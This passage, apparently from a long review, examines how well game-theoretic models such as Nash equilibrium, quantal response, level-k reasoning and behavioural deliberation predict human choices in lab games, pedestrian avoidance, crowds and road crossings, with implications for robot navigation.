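With $\lambda=0.05$ and payoffs in cents, the solution is 82 per cent Top and 22 per cent Left. More column players choose Left by mistake than the one in eight that would leave Row indifferent, so Top, which pays 320 cents against Left, becomes the better choice. The model correctly predicts that most row players choose Top, but no value of $\lambda$ puts their share above about 85 per cent, and Goeree and Holt observed 96 per cent.

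Level-k reasoning is the other explanation. It keeps the best responses and drops the accurate beliefs. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at level $k$ best responds to players at level $k-1$:

$$a_k=\text{best response to }a_{k-1}$$

In the guessing game, a level-$k$ player guesses $50\times(2/3)^k$, which gives 33, 22, 15 and so on. Nagel's students clustered around the first two. In the 320-cent game, a level-1 row player expects Left half the time, so Top is worth 180 cents on average and Bottom 60. A level-1 column player expects Top half the time, so Left and Right are equally good. A level-2 column player expects Top and chooses Right. If about a third of the column players were at level 1 and split evenly, and the rest were at level 2, then 84 per cent would choose Right, as they did.

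The two models differ in what they assume the person believes. In a quantal response equilibrium she makes mistakes but correctly estimates how often the robot goes. In level-k reasoning she always thinks the others reason one step less than she does, so her estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time. A robot could then predict her well only by working out what she wrongly expects of it.

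McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as players' mistakes shrink to zero, the usual version of quantal response equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium, and that in almost every game it selects a single one. This gives a modeller a way to choose among Nash equilibria, but the proof does not show that people would choose the same one.

A more serious objection is that the model can rule out too little. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the modeller may choose how the mistakes are distributed, the model can fit any behaviour in any game with simultaneous moves, even under strong restrictions on that choice. The model becomes testable once the modeller commits to more, for example to the formula above with one $\lambda$ for every game, which fails at 96 per cent.

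### Ninety thousand choices

A good test fits the models on some games and scores them on others. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) did this on a far larger scale than any earlier study. It used 2,416 games, counting each game once from each player's side. Each game had two players with two options each, payoffs from 1 to 50 points, and at least one pure equilibrium. Online, 4,673 people in the United States played 20 games each, making 93,460 choices. Because they met a new opponent in every game and learned nothing about the results until the end, their choices show how people play a game they have never seen before. At the end, they received a bonus of up to 50 cents based on one randomly chosen game.

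Zhu and colleagues scored each model by how much of the predictable pattern in people's choices it captured. Random guessing scores 0 per cent, and a neural network trained directly on the choices, with no game theory built in, scores 100 per cent.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% |
| One step of reasoning, with mistakes and risk aversion | 82% |
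| Two steps, with mistakes, risk aversion and a separate belief about other people's mistakes | 86% |
| The same two-step model, with both kinds of mistake varying from game to game | 96% |
| The same, with the number of steps varying too | 97% |

The figure for the quantal response equilibrium comes from the supplement to the preprint by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), which also gives the prediction errors. Expressed as a typical error in the predicted share of people choosing an action, these are about 40 percentage points for the Nash equilibrium, 30 for random guessing, 15 for the one-step model and 9 for the neural network. The Nash equilibrium was therefore worse than guessing on this measure, and its 22 per cent reflects only how well its predictions correlate with people's choices.

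Part of the gap comes from how predictions are scored. A pure equilibrium predicts that everybody will choose the same action, so if 70 per cent of people choose it, the prediction is off by 30 percentage points, even though that action is the more common one. The equilibrium may therefore be more useful than its score suggests to a robot that needs only the likelier outcome of an encounter. It is still a poor guide for a robot that needs to know how often it will be wrong, because it gives zero probability to the action the other 30 per cent choose.

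The jump from 86 to 96 per cent came from letting the amount of noise depend on the game. The same population best responds fairly reliably in some games and erratically in others, and the variation in people's own mistakes mattered more than the variation in their beliefs about others' mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that games were noisier when they took more steps of reasoning to solve and when one player could win much more than the other. Games were less noisy when some equilibrium gave both players the most they could get. The doorway game has no such equilibrium, since each side's favourite outcome is the one where the other waits. In a second experiment with 500 new games and 1,008 new people, players took longer and reported less confidence about their choices in games that were harder by these measures, though both correlations were modest, at 0.23 and 0.24.

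This matters for anyone who estimates a person's carelessness in one setting and applies the estimate in another. Someone who yields predictably in a quiet corridor may not do so at a crossing with two robots and a cyclist, even if her objective is the same. As Zhu and colleagues point out, real encounters are also more ambiguous than a payoff table. Their players could take their time and read every payoff, including the opponent's, whereas people at a doorway have to judge the payoffs by eye while walking.

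### Playing against a machine that adapts

People who play once without feedback get little chance to learn. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, gave them plenty. Each of three experiments had 20 new participants, whom the researchers recruited online. A participant moved a cursor left or right, which set a number $h$ between −1 and 1, and watched a bar on the screen. Their instruction was to keep the bar as small as possible. Its height depended on $h$ and on a number $m$ that a machine chose and the participant never saw:

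$$c_H=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125}$$

The machine had its own cost, $c_M=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm$, which is lowest for a given $h$ when $m=h$. The two costs are neither identical nor directly opposed, as when a person and a robot both need to avoid a collision but each also has a destination to reach.

In the first experiment, the machine changed $m$ during each 40-second trial in whatever direction lowered its own cost, at one of seven speeds. At speed zero it held $m$ at −0.2, which is its half of the Nash equilibrium, and the participants' half is also −0.2. At the highest speed it adjusted at once, so that $m$ always equalled $h$. The bar's height then depends on the cursor alone:

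$$c_H(h,h)=0.4h^2-0.16h+0.096$$

This is lowest at $h=0.2$. The point where both numbers are 0.2 is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one side (here, the person) leads and the other responds. As the machine sped up, the participants' typical choices moved from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium. At speed zero, their choices differed significantly from the Stackelberg point but not from the Nash point, and at the highest speed it was the other way round.

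In the second experiment, the machine modelled how the person responded to it. It followed a rule that made $m$ depend on $h$, shifted the rule slightly between two 20-second trials, and measured how far the participant's $h$ moved in response. It then chose the best rule for itself given that response, and repeated this ten times. In theory the process ends where each side correctly predicts how the other responds and does the best it can given that prediction, which economists call a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The machine's rules shifted significantly towards that point, but the shift in the participants' actions was too small to tell from chance.

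In the third experiment, the machine tried two slightly different rules in each pair of trials and moved its rule toward the one that gave it a lower cost. It ended up close to its own ideal outcome, with both numbers at zero. If the machine plays $m=\tfrac{5}{11}h$, the two terms in the participant's cost that would push the participant away from zero, $\tfrac{2}{15}h$ and $-\tfrac{22}{75}m$, cancel exactly, so any movement away from zero makes the bar taller. The participants were still making the bar as small as they could, but the machine's rule determined where it was smallest.

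The table gives the theoretical end point for each way of adapting. The costs follow from the two formulas.

| What the machine does | End point | $h$, $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds still at −0.2 | Nash | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Matches the person at once | Stackelberg, person leading | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Measures how the person responds | Consistent conjectures | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
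| Adjusts its rule to cut its own cost | Machine's ideal | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The person does worst at the Nash equilibrium, and is better off even when the machine steers the game to suit itself.

These experiments show that people best respond well when they can find the answer by trial and error, and that the machine's way of adapting then determines which equilibrium results. This is a narrower finding than that people find Nash equilibria. At speed zero the machine was already at its equilibrium value, so the participants only had to find the lowest point of a curve, with a moving bar to guide them. They didn't need to think about the machine's aims, or even know that there was a machine. Chasnov and colleagues note that if the participants had adjusted their choices by small steps downhill, as the machine did, its speed would have made no difference to where they ended up.

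A robot can therefore mispredict a person even if it has her objective exactly right and she best responds. If it computes a Nash equilibrium but reacts to her within a fraction of a second, she will learn to lead. In this game, the robot would predict −0.2 and observe 0.2.

*Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) repeated the first experiment with five machine speeds and 30 new participants, and again found a shift from Nash to Stackelberg as the machine sped up. When another group saw the cost displayed differently, their choices at slow speeds were even closer to the Nash equilibrium. A person crossing a road has no cost display, so how quickly she finds her best response may depend on how clearly the situation shows the cost of each choice.

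### A machine that looks for the person's optimum

If people reliably best respond, a machine built to help them might not need to know their objective. Isa, Ratliff and Burden tested this in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum* (2025), using a cost that the person and the machine shared but only the person could see, $c=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2$. The screen showed the cost as the size of a circle, which the participant tried to keep small. The machine observed only the actions.

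The machine keeps a guess, $\hat h$ and $\hat m$, at the pair of actions that would be best for the participant. In one trial it holds still at $\hat m$ and takes the participant's final action as its new $\hat h$. In the other trial it moves with the participant, playing $m=(h-\hat h)+\hat m$, and takes the final value of $m$ as its new $\hat m$. Suppose the guess is $\hat h=0$ and $\hat m=0.4$, when the true optimum is zero for both. In the moving trial the circle's size depends on $h^2+(h+0.4)^2$, which is smallest at $h=-0.2$. That brings $m$ to 0.2, which halves the machine's error. If the participant responds perfectly, the error halves again in every round.

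In the main experiment, 80 people played ten rounds each, with the machine starting from one of eight wrong guesses. The machine's guess converged on the optimum from all eight, much as the calculation predicts. Three further experiments with 20 people each gave the person, the machine or both a second dimension to control, and the machine found the optimum there too. Participants found it harder to control two dimensions, so Isa and colleagues lengthened those trials from 10 seconds to 25.

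This avoids the problem that many objectives fit the same behaviour, because the machine never estimates an objective. But it has to probe the person repeatedly and rely on the responses. The researchers also removed anyone who failed five times to get near the smallest circle in a check trial, so the algorithm worked only with people who had shown they could find a minimum. The larger limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the experimenter prescribed the cost. Someone walking past a robot has a cost that nobody prescribed, and would not tolerate ten rounds of probing.

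### When practice helps

Repeated play brings people close to an equilibrium in some games and not in others, even when they know the payoffs. In Nagel's guessing game, guesses fell towards 0 over four rounds as players saw the previous averages. Practice has much less effect in matching pennies with one raised payoff. Goeree and Holt cite experiments in which row players still favoured the option with the high payoff after as many as 50 rounds.

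How closely people play the equilibrium depends partly on how much a mistake costs them. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, and the player who claimed more also pays a penalty to the other. Each player earns most by claiming one cent less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the size of the penalty. When Goeree and Holt set the penalty at 180 cents, nearly 80 per cent of players chose 180. With a penalty of 5 cents, about the same share chose 300. Practice did not narrow the gap between low and high penalties in a repeated version with claims from 80 to 200. With a penalty of 5, the average claim rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth, further from the equilibrium of 80. With a penalty of 80, the last three rounds averaged 81.

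Practice can also lead people to an equilibrium that none of them would have chosen. In another of Goeree and Holt's games, two players each choose an effort level from 110 to 170, and each earns the lower of the two levels minus the cost of their own effort. Any matching pair is an equilibrium, and both players earn the most when they both choose 170. Most players chose the top level when effort cost little and the bottom level when it cost a lot. Goeree and Holt report from earlier work that people who play games like this repeatedly may start near the best equilibrium and drift to the worst.

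Meeting the same opponent again changes the game. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reanalyses data on people playing a prisoner's dilemma, where betraying the other player always pays better in a single round. People cooperated 9 per cent of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, and 38 per cent of the time when it had a 75 per cent chance of continuing. A delivery robot that passes the same residents every morning is therefore in a different game from one that meets a stranger, even though the payoff table for a single meeting would be the same.

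People also notice when an opponent is predictable. In the rock-paper-scissors data from the same work, 36 of 90 players let the result of one round influence their next choice, which the mixed equilibrium rules out. But people won more rounds than they lost against computer players that followed a fixed rule. A robot that always yields, or always hesitates for the same half-second, gives people a pattern they can learn and use.

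These results suggest that people come close to an equilibrium when they can see the consequences of each choice, when mistakes greatly reduce their payoff, and when the other side behaves steadily enough to learn from. At a doorway, though, someone who steps out in front of a robot finds out at once whether it brakes, while someone who waits finds out only that she lost 2 seconds, not whether the robot would have stopped for her. If most people begin by waiting, they may never learn that they could have gone first, and they and the robot will settle on the equilibrium in which the robot goes first.

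## People walking past each other

Unlike in a laboratory game, no experimenter sets the payoffs for people walking past each other, so anyone who tests whether they play an equilibrium also has to assume an objective for them. *Understanding Human Avoidance Behavior* (Turnwald, Althoff and colleagues, 2016) reports such a test with five different objectives.

### Recorded walks as moves in a game

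Turnwald and colleagues laid out three marks at each end of a recording area and had eight people walk between them in pairs. Partners started at opposite ends, and both knew all the starts and goals. There were 17 scenes, each a different combination of starts and goals, and the paths crossed in 10 of them. Two pairs walked every scene ten times and the other two walked it five times, giving 510 encounters and 1,020 recorded trajectories.

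These recordings then supplied the moves. Take the scene in which one person walks from mark 1 to mark C while the partner walks from mark A to mark 3. The first person's possible actions are all the walks that this person ever made from 1 to C, including those past a partner who was heading somewhere else. The partner's actions are all of the partner's walks from A to 3. Every combination of one walk from each set is a cell in a table, and each walker $i$ has a cost in that cell:

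$$J_i(a_1,a_2)=\hat J(a_i)+\tilde J_i(a_1,a_2)$$

The first term depends only on the walker's own walk, for example on its length. In four of the five objectives, the second term is infinite if the two walks would collide and zero otherwise. Two walks count as colliding if the walkers would ever be closer together than that pair came in any of their real encounters.

A computer finds the equilibria by checking every cell. A cell is an equilibrium if walker 1 has no lower-cost cell in the same column and walker 2 has none in the same row. In the researchers' small example, two people meet on a pavement and each has five possible paths, with costs from 1 to 5. The table has four equilibria. In three of them, the walkers' costs are 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. In the fourth, both have a cost of 4, because each has gone a long way round and neither can switch to a shorter path without hitting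 the other.

As in the doorway game, the exact size of the collision cost does not matter once it exceeds the cost of the longest detour, provided each walker always has a path that avoids the other.

### What the similarity test measures

For each scene, Turnwald and colleagues measured how far the equilibrium pairs of walks were from the pairs that people had actually walked together. They did the same for the remaining pairs in the table, which combine walks from different occasions. They measured distance with dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes time to line up two paths and then adds up the gaps between them. An objective succeeded in a scene if its equilibrium pairs had a significantly smaller median distance than the remaining pairs. Plain path length succeeded in all 17 scenes.

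The test is fairly forgiving. Every walk in the table came from a person doing the same task, so the model never had to produce a human-looking path. In some of the remaining pairs the walkers would have collided, and any rule that avoids collisions has an advantage over those. Where a scene had several equilibria, the researchers compared all of them with the real walks, so the test does not show which one people settle on. A stricter test would check whether people's choices shift with the situation as a game predicts. Soni and Fox did this with pedestrians facing an automated vehicle, and found that yielding followed the S-shaped curve their model predicted.

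The comparison with a simpler model is more informative. In that model, each walker assumes that the other will head for their goal at a constant speed, and picks the walk that best meets their own objective while avoiding this predicted path. When two people meet head-on, both dodge a partner they expect to walk straight on, so both may go further out of their way than they need to. With path length as the objective, this model succeeded in 10 scenes and the equilibrium model succeeded in 17. Both were tested on the same recorded walks, so the difference comes from how each walker takes account of the other.

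Constant-speed prediction is a weak baseline, though. *A Model of the Sidewalk Salsa* (Siebinga, 2024) gives each walker a plan, a probabilistic belief about the other's movements and a limit on acceptable risk. A walker replans only when the risk exceeds that limit. Neither walker computes an equilibrium, yet in simulations the model reproduces the "sidewalk salsa", in which two people keep stepping to the same side. Turnwald's experiment did not test a model of this kind.

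Turnwald and colleagues also tried a sequential game, in which one walker chooses and the other sees the choice and responds. The walker who usually entered the recording area first chose first. This version fits earlier findings that the person who passes first adjusts less, but with path length it succeeded in only 13 scenes. This is weak evidence against the sequential game, because it has fewer equilibria to compare, which makes a significant result harder to reach, and because the model fixed the order for a whole scene although the order could change between repetitions. The median distances in the two versions did not differ significantly.

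### Why the crudest objective did best

The table gives the number of scenes, out of 17, in which each objective succeeded.

| What the walker tries to keep low | Simultaneous game | Sequential game | Each predicts the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 17 | 13 | 10 |
| Curvature, weighted by distance from the goal | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Time | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Time, acceleration and facing away from the goal | 13 | 12 | 8 |
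| Straying from the goal direction or preferred speed, and closeness to the other person | 10 | 10 | 2 |

Other researchers had fitted the objectives with curvature and acceleration to people walking alone. Each did worse than its plain counterpart, length or time. Turnwald and colleagues suggest that objectives learned from people walking alone are too specific for a space with other people in it. For instance, someone who has to dodge may care less about facing the goal. This explanation is plausible, but the gap was only one scene in each case.

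The gap between length and time is larger, and ordinary variation in pace may account for it. A person who shifts 30 centimetres sideways halfway along a 4-metre walk adds about 4.5 centimetres to the path, or 1 per cent. If their pace varies by 5 per cent between repetitions, a time-based cost mostly ranks walks by pace, so the equilibrium tends to contain unusually fast walks instead of typical ones. The similarity measure also does not penalise differences in pace, which favours objectives that ignore pace.

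The objective with the closeness penalty had the lowest score. Its penalty depends on $d$, the distance in metres at which the two would pass if both kept their current velocity:

$$e^{-d^2/(2\sigma^2)},\qquad \sigma=0.361$$

The model's penalty for passing at 40 centimetres is about six times its penalty at 80. This kept the equilibrium pairs further apart than real walkers, from which a reader could easily conclude that walkers don't mind closeness much.

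A further check casts doubt on that conclusion. Turnwald and colleagues replaced the Nash equilibrium with Pareto optimality, which selects the pairs where neither walker could do better without making the other worse off. This raised the number of successful scenes from 10 to 15 for the closeness objective. Results for the other four objectives did not change significantly, because when collisions are the only interaction, every Pareto-optimal pair is also an equilibrium. The low score may therefore come from assuming that each walker considers only their own objective, since people could dislike closeness and still cooperate to keep detours short.

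### A planner that people mistake for a person

*Human-Like Motion Planning Based on Game Theoretic Decision Making* (Turnwald and Wollherr, 2018) builds path length into a planner for robots and animated figures. The planner can't use recorded walks, so it generates a varied set of possible paths for everybody by random search and finds the equilibria among them, repeating this ten times a second. When people are present, it finds the equilibrium from the previous round that their movement most resembled and continues with the new equilibrium closest to it.

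The researchers tested the planner by asking people whether a movement came from a human. In an online study, 227 people watched clips of walking figures. They judged 71 per cent of the real human movements to be human and 69 per cent of the planner's. The rate was 43 per cent for reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method that picks collision-free velocities, and 30 per cent for a model that treats walkers as particles repelling each other. In a second study, 27 people wearing headsets walked past a figure controlled by either the experimenter or a planner. They judged the figure to be human in 66 per cent of rounds when the experimenter controlled it and 60 per cent when the game-based planner did, a difference that was not significant.

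However, they were less comfortable with the planner than with the experimenter. On a scale from 1 for very comfortable to 9 for not comfortable at all, they gave the experimenter 2.70 on average and the planner 3.84. The planner also started to avoid them later and passed closer, at 0.84 metres on average against 1.04 for the experimenter. This follows from its objective, which treats each person as a circle with a radius of 37.5 centimetres. Any distance above 75 centimetres between centres counts as safe, and a wider one has no extra value, so the shortest safe path passes close to the other person.

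Here a misspecified objective produced movement that people accepted as human but did not like. A robot that used the same objective to predict people would expect them to come closer than they do.

A planner can also do well with a wrong assumption about how people respond. Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) compute an equilibrium in *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* in which each agent has a probability distribution over paths instead of a single path. They tested their planner on 33 scenes from recordings of real pedestrians, with an average of 44 people per scene. It collided once, while the route planner it builds on collided 37 times without the game. The recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, so they never cooperated as the equilibrium assumed. The planner compensated by replanning quickly from new observations. The particle model, which uses no game,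 also collided only once.

### Preferences measured in open space

Objectives learned from people walking alone did slightly worse in Turnwald's scenes. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) argue in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that this kind of error can be much more serious at a doorway. In their example, a robot and a person approach a door from opposite sides, and the door is wide enough for both. The researchers represent each agent at every moment by a bell curve over positions. The curve is centred where the agent would be if nothing were in the way, and its width, which they call flexibility, represents how willing the agent is to stray from there.

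If the robot predicts the person's path before planning its own, it makes an unnecessary detour, as in the freezing robot problem. If it plans both paths together but uses the width it measured in the open room, it predicts that she will slow down before the door and dart through the gap, and it plans an equally aggressive path for itself. If it lets both curves change as the two approach, it predicts that they will pass through the door side by side.

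The last method keeps each curve as close as it can to its usual shape while limiting how much the two overlap:

$$\int P_r(x)\,P_h(x)\,dx$$

If the centres are 0.8 metres apart and both curves have a standard deviation of 0.4 metres, the overlap is 0.26. If both standard deviations fall to 0.2 metres with the centres unchanged, the overlap falls to 0.026. Two people who walk more precisely can therefore share a doorway that would be too narrow if they wandered as they do in a lobby.

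The person may have the same objective in the lobby and at the door, but her movement also depends on the space around her. A robot that treats her movement in the lobby as purely a fixed preference will wrongly expect her to move the same way at the door. The researchers call their case study anecdotal, since it simulates one encounter with no human participants. It shows how the error could arise, but not whether real people narrow their paths in this way.

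### Looking only a short way ahead

Most inverse games assume that people care equally about every moment in the planning period. Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, drop this assumption. Each agent's objective becomes

$$J^i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\gamma^i)^t\,C^i(x_t,u_t;\theta^i)$$

where $C^i$ is the cost of one time step and $\gamma^i$ is a discount factor, which the robot estimates along with the other parameters. At $\gamma=1$ all moments count equally. With steps of a tenth of a second and $\gamma=0.9$, a cost one second ahead has 35 per cent of its full weight, and a cost two and a half seconds ahead has 7 per cent.

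A made-up example shows how a robot can mistake this short-sightedness for a preference. Suppose a person's objective gives a close pass a penalty of 5 and a sidestep that avoids it a penalty of 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a close pass two seconds ahead weighs only 0.6, so she keeps straight on. A robot that assumes no discounting infers that her penalty for a close pass is less than 1. Half a second before they meet, the close pass weighs 2.95 and she steps aside, even if a hurried sidestep has a penalty of 2. The robot predicted her choice correctly at a distance, but at close range, where accuracy matters more for safety, it still wrongly expects her to walk straight on.

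Armstrong and colleagues set their first experiment at a crosswalk by the University of Texas at Austin, where the lights let everybody cross at once and students cut across diagonally. The two walkers are simulated delivery robots with short-sighted objectives, so the experiment tests whether the method can recover a discount factor that the agents actually have. In a typical run, the estimate was within 0.3 per cent of the true value. But many pairs of discount factors fitted almost equally well, as long as the two agents' values were similar and above about 0.5, so the researchers added a mild preference for far-sighted estimates.

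Their evidence from real people is about six and a half seconds of drone footage from an intersection in Aachen, Germany, in which two pedestrians cross while one car waits to turn and another follows it. The method reproduced the movements better than a version with $\gamma$ fixed at 1, which also placed people's goals further from the true ones. A model without discounting can therefore fit short-sighted movement by inferring the wrong destination. However, this is a single scene, and the method had an extra parameter to adjust for each agent, so it would probably have fitted somewhat better even if nobody discounted the future.

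### When people can't see what is coming

Experiments on standing crowds suggest that short-sightedness can come from what people know. Researchers moved a cylinder through dense crowds of people who faced it, faced in random directions, or stood with their backs to it. In *Pedestrians in static crowds are not grains, but game players*, Bonnemain, Butano and colleagues (2022) modelled the people facing the cylinder as players in a game. Butano, Appert-Rolland and Ullmo (2023) extended the model to all three conditions in *Discounted Mean-Field Game model of a dense static crowd with variable information*.

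The model is a mean-field game, in which each person responds to the average density of the crowd instead of to individual neighbours. In equilibrium, people's movements produce the density they expect. Butano and colleagues do not assume that people solve the model's equations. They compare anticipating how a crowd will move to knowing where a thrown ball will land, which people learn from experience without doing physics.

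People who faced the cylinder moved sideways well before it arrived. They briefly accepted tighter crowding to get out of its way sooner, and moved back once it had passed. People facing in random directions cleared a shorter corridor in front of it. When everyone had their backs to it, they piled up ahead of it, as grains do in front of a moving object. The model accounts for all three patterns with one added parameter $k$, which weights a cost at a later time $\tau$ by $e^{-k(\tau-t)}$, so that people look about $1/k$ seconds ahead.

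A robot that approached a person from behind and fitted an undiscounted objective to her movements would infer that she doesn't mind being crowded, which would mislead it once she turned round. The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from sight alone, because the experimenters also told the people with their backs turned not to anticipate. The comparison uses maps of average density, so it tests the crowd's overall movement rather than individual choices.

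## Pedestrians and vehicles at a crossing

Two experiments on road crossing reached different conclusions about whether people play a Nash equilibrium. In both, a pedestrian and a vehicle head for the same spot and one has to go first, as in the doorway game. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, linked a pedestrian simulator to a driving simulator and concluded that road users do not follow the equilibrium. Soni and Fox put people in front of a real automated vehicle and found that an equilibrium model fitted their yielding closely. The two teams computed equilibria of different games, and one model had to explain much more than the other.

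### Thirty-two pairs in linked simulators

The driver sat in part of a real car inside a projection dome. The pedestrian stood in a room with the street projected on its walls and floor. Each could see the other move, although the driver saw the pedestrian only as a cluster of pink spheres. A bus stop hid the approaching car until a tone told the pedestrian to step up to the kerb, when the car was between 3 and 7 seconds away. Half of the crossings were zebra crossings, where British rules give pedestrians priority, and half had no markings. Each of the 32 pairs met 40 times. The researchers told both people to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but also wanted to stay safe.

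At the zebra crossings, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first every time, and all 32 did so when the car was at least 5 seconds away. At the unmarked crossings, hardly anyone went first at the shortest gap, and just over 80 per cent did at the longest. Three people never went first there. Kalantari (2023), in *Modelling vehicle-pedestrian interactions at unsignalised locations employing game-theoretic models*, also found that people went first less often when they had waited longer since their previous crossing.

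### Two sets of payoffs

Kalantari and colleagues built four game models by solving each of two payoff tables in two ways. They adapted the simpler table from earlier work by Wu and colleagues. Each cell lists the driver's payoff first and the pedestrian's second.

| | Pedestrian goes | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver goes | $-k-act_v$, $\;-k-act_p$ | $k+at_v$, $\;k-at_p$ |
| Driver waits | $k-at_v$, $\;k+at_p$ | $k-at_v$, $\;k-at_p$ |

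Here $t_v$ is the time until the car arrives and $t_p$ is the time the pedestrian needs to cross. The danger $k$ is the car's speed divided by its distance, so it grows as the car gets closer. The weight $a$ sets how much a second matters compared with danger, and $c$, which is at least 1, adds to the time lost if both go and have to brake or jump back.

One way to solve the table is to find the mixed equilibrium. The pedestrian must go just often enough to leave the driver indifferent between going and waiting, which gives

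$$p=\frac{2at_v}{2k+(1+c)\,at_v}$$

As in the doorway game, the formula contains the other side's time, $t_v$, but not the pedestrian's own time, $t_p$. It also has no term for road markings, so for the same gap it predicts the same behaviour at a zebra crossing and at an unmarked one, although people behaved very differently at the two.

The researchers' own table accounts for road markings by multiplying the danger by $n$ for whoever goes without priority. Anyone who waits loses both the time the car takes to arrive and the time the pedestrian takes to cross, and if both wait, both lose time. Real road users plausibly care about all of these things, but with this table the mixed equilibrium did worse at unmarked crossings than any other model in the study.

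### Why better payoffs made the equilibrium worse

A worked example shows what goes wrong. Suppose each second has a weight $a$ of 0.2, the pedestrian needs 3.5 seconds to cross, $c$ is 1.8, and both $n$ and the extra cost of both waiting are 1.2. These made-up values lie within the ranges the study allowed. Let $k$ be one divided by the number of seconds until the car arrives. The middle column of the table gives the mixed equilibrium from the study's formula, and the last column gives the result of the behavioural solution method, which the next part explains.

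| Crossing and gap | Pedestrian goes first, mixed formula | Pedestrian goes first, behavioural method |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra, car 2 seconds away | 56% | nearly 100% |
| Zebra, car 6 seconds away | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Unmarked, car 2 seconds away | 92% | 2% |
| Unmarked, car 6 seconds away | 87% | nearly 100% |

According to the formula, pedestrians step out in front of a car 2 seconds away more often where the driver has priority than where the pedestrian does. This is because the pedestrian has to go often enough to keep the driver undecided. At an unmarked crossing the driver has priority, so going is more attractive to the driver, and the pedestrian would have to go more often. The reversal doesn't depend on the numbers chosen here. Whenever the formula gives a probability of at most 100 per cent at a zebra crossing, it gives at least as high a probability at an unmarked crossing with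 the same gap. The row players in Goeree and Holt's matching pennies exposed the same weakness.

The formula has a second problem at long gaps. When the car is 6 seconds away in this example, the pedestrian is better off going, whatever the driver does, so the only Nash equilibrium is that the pedestrian always goes first. The formula still gives 84 or 87 per cent, because it is based only on the driver being indifferent.

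### What the behavioural model adds

The other solution method replaces the single equilibrium calculation with a process of deliberation. Kalantari and colleagues took it from the dual accumulator model, which psychologists had tested on economic games, and changed it slightly. Each side starts with no preference between going and waiting. At every step, it works out how well each of its actions would do against its current guess about the other side, and moves its running valuation part of the way towards that figure. Writing $s$ for an agent's own action, $r$ for the other agent's action and $u_i$ for the payoffs,

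$$V_i(s)\leftarrow(1-\omega)\,V_i(s)+\omega\sum_r P_j(r)\,u_i(s,r),\qquad P_i(s)=\frac{e^{\lambda V_i(s)}}{\sum_{s'}e^{\lambda V_i(s')}}$$

The number $\omega$ sets how quickly valuations change, and $\lambda$ sets how reliably an agent picks the better action. Both sides repeat the step until their probabilities change by less than 0.001.

Once the valuations stop changing, each equals the average payoff of that action against the other side's actual probabilities. The behavioural method therefore ends at a quantal response equilibrium. The deliberation selects one equilibrium when the game has several. In the example of an unmarked crossing with the car 2 seconds away, it is a Nash equilibrium for the driver to go while the pedestrian waits, and also for the pedestrian to go while the driver waits. The process starts from an even guess. The driver soon comes to prefer going, the pedestrian's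 valuation of going falls, and the driver ends up going first. At the zebra crossing, the same process ends with the pedestrian going first.

In the last column of the example, where $\lambda$ is 5, the pedestrian's choice in every row almost exactly matches a pure Nash equilibrium. If $\lambda$ were 1, the pedestrian at the unmarked crossing would go first 42 per cent of the time when the car is 2 seconds away, which is far from any Nash equilibrium of that game. How far the behavioural model departs from Nash therefore depends on the fitted $\lambda$, which sets how careless the players are.

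Kalantari's thesis gives the errors for all the models and for a logistic regression that does not use game theory. The regression predicts whether the pedestrian goes first from the gap, the waiting time and the type of crossing. The error is the typical difference between the predicted and observed probability of going first. The BIC is a score that penalises a model for each free parameter, and lower is better.

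| Model | Error, zebra | Error, unmarked | Free parameters | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple payoffs, mixed equilibrium (the baseline) | 0.262 | 0.339 | 96 | 1778 |
| Simple payoffs, behavioural | 0.209 | 0.290 | 99 | 1667 |
| Revised payoffs, mixed equilibrium | 0.237 | 0.568 | 160 | 2810 |
| Revised payoffs, behavioural | 0.088 | 0.139 | 162 | 1541 |
| Logistic regression, no game | 0.150 | 0.195 | 128 | 1544 |

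The article reports that the best model improves on the baseline by 70 per cent at marked crossings and 67 per cent at unmarked ones. The errors in the thesis imply slightly smaller reductions of 66 and 59 per cent. Both sets of figures reflect changes to the payoffs and the solution method together, so they don't isolate the effect of either. Keeping the revised payoffs and changing only the method cuts the error at unmarked crossings from 0.568 to 0.139. This adds just two parameters, so extra flexibility can't explain much of the gain.

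Kalantari and colleagues conclude that drivers and pedestrians do not play the Nash equilibrium when they interact at crossings without signals. Their evidence is strong against the mixed equilibrium but much weaker against pure equilibria, which they did not test and which their best model can closely approximate. They think a different payoff table is unlikely to make the mixed equilibrium match observed behaviour, because each player's probabilities in it depend only on the opposing player's payoffs. The reversal in the worked example supports their view.

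The regression, however, has almost the same BIC as the best game model, even though it includes no opponent, beliefs or equilibrium. A designer who wants to know only who will go first at a crossing like these can get most of that information from the gap and the markings.

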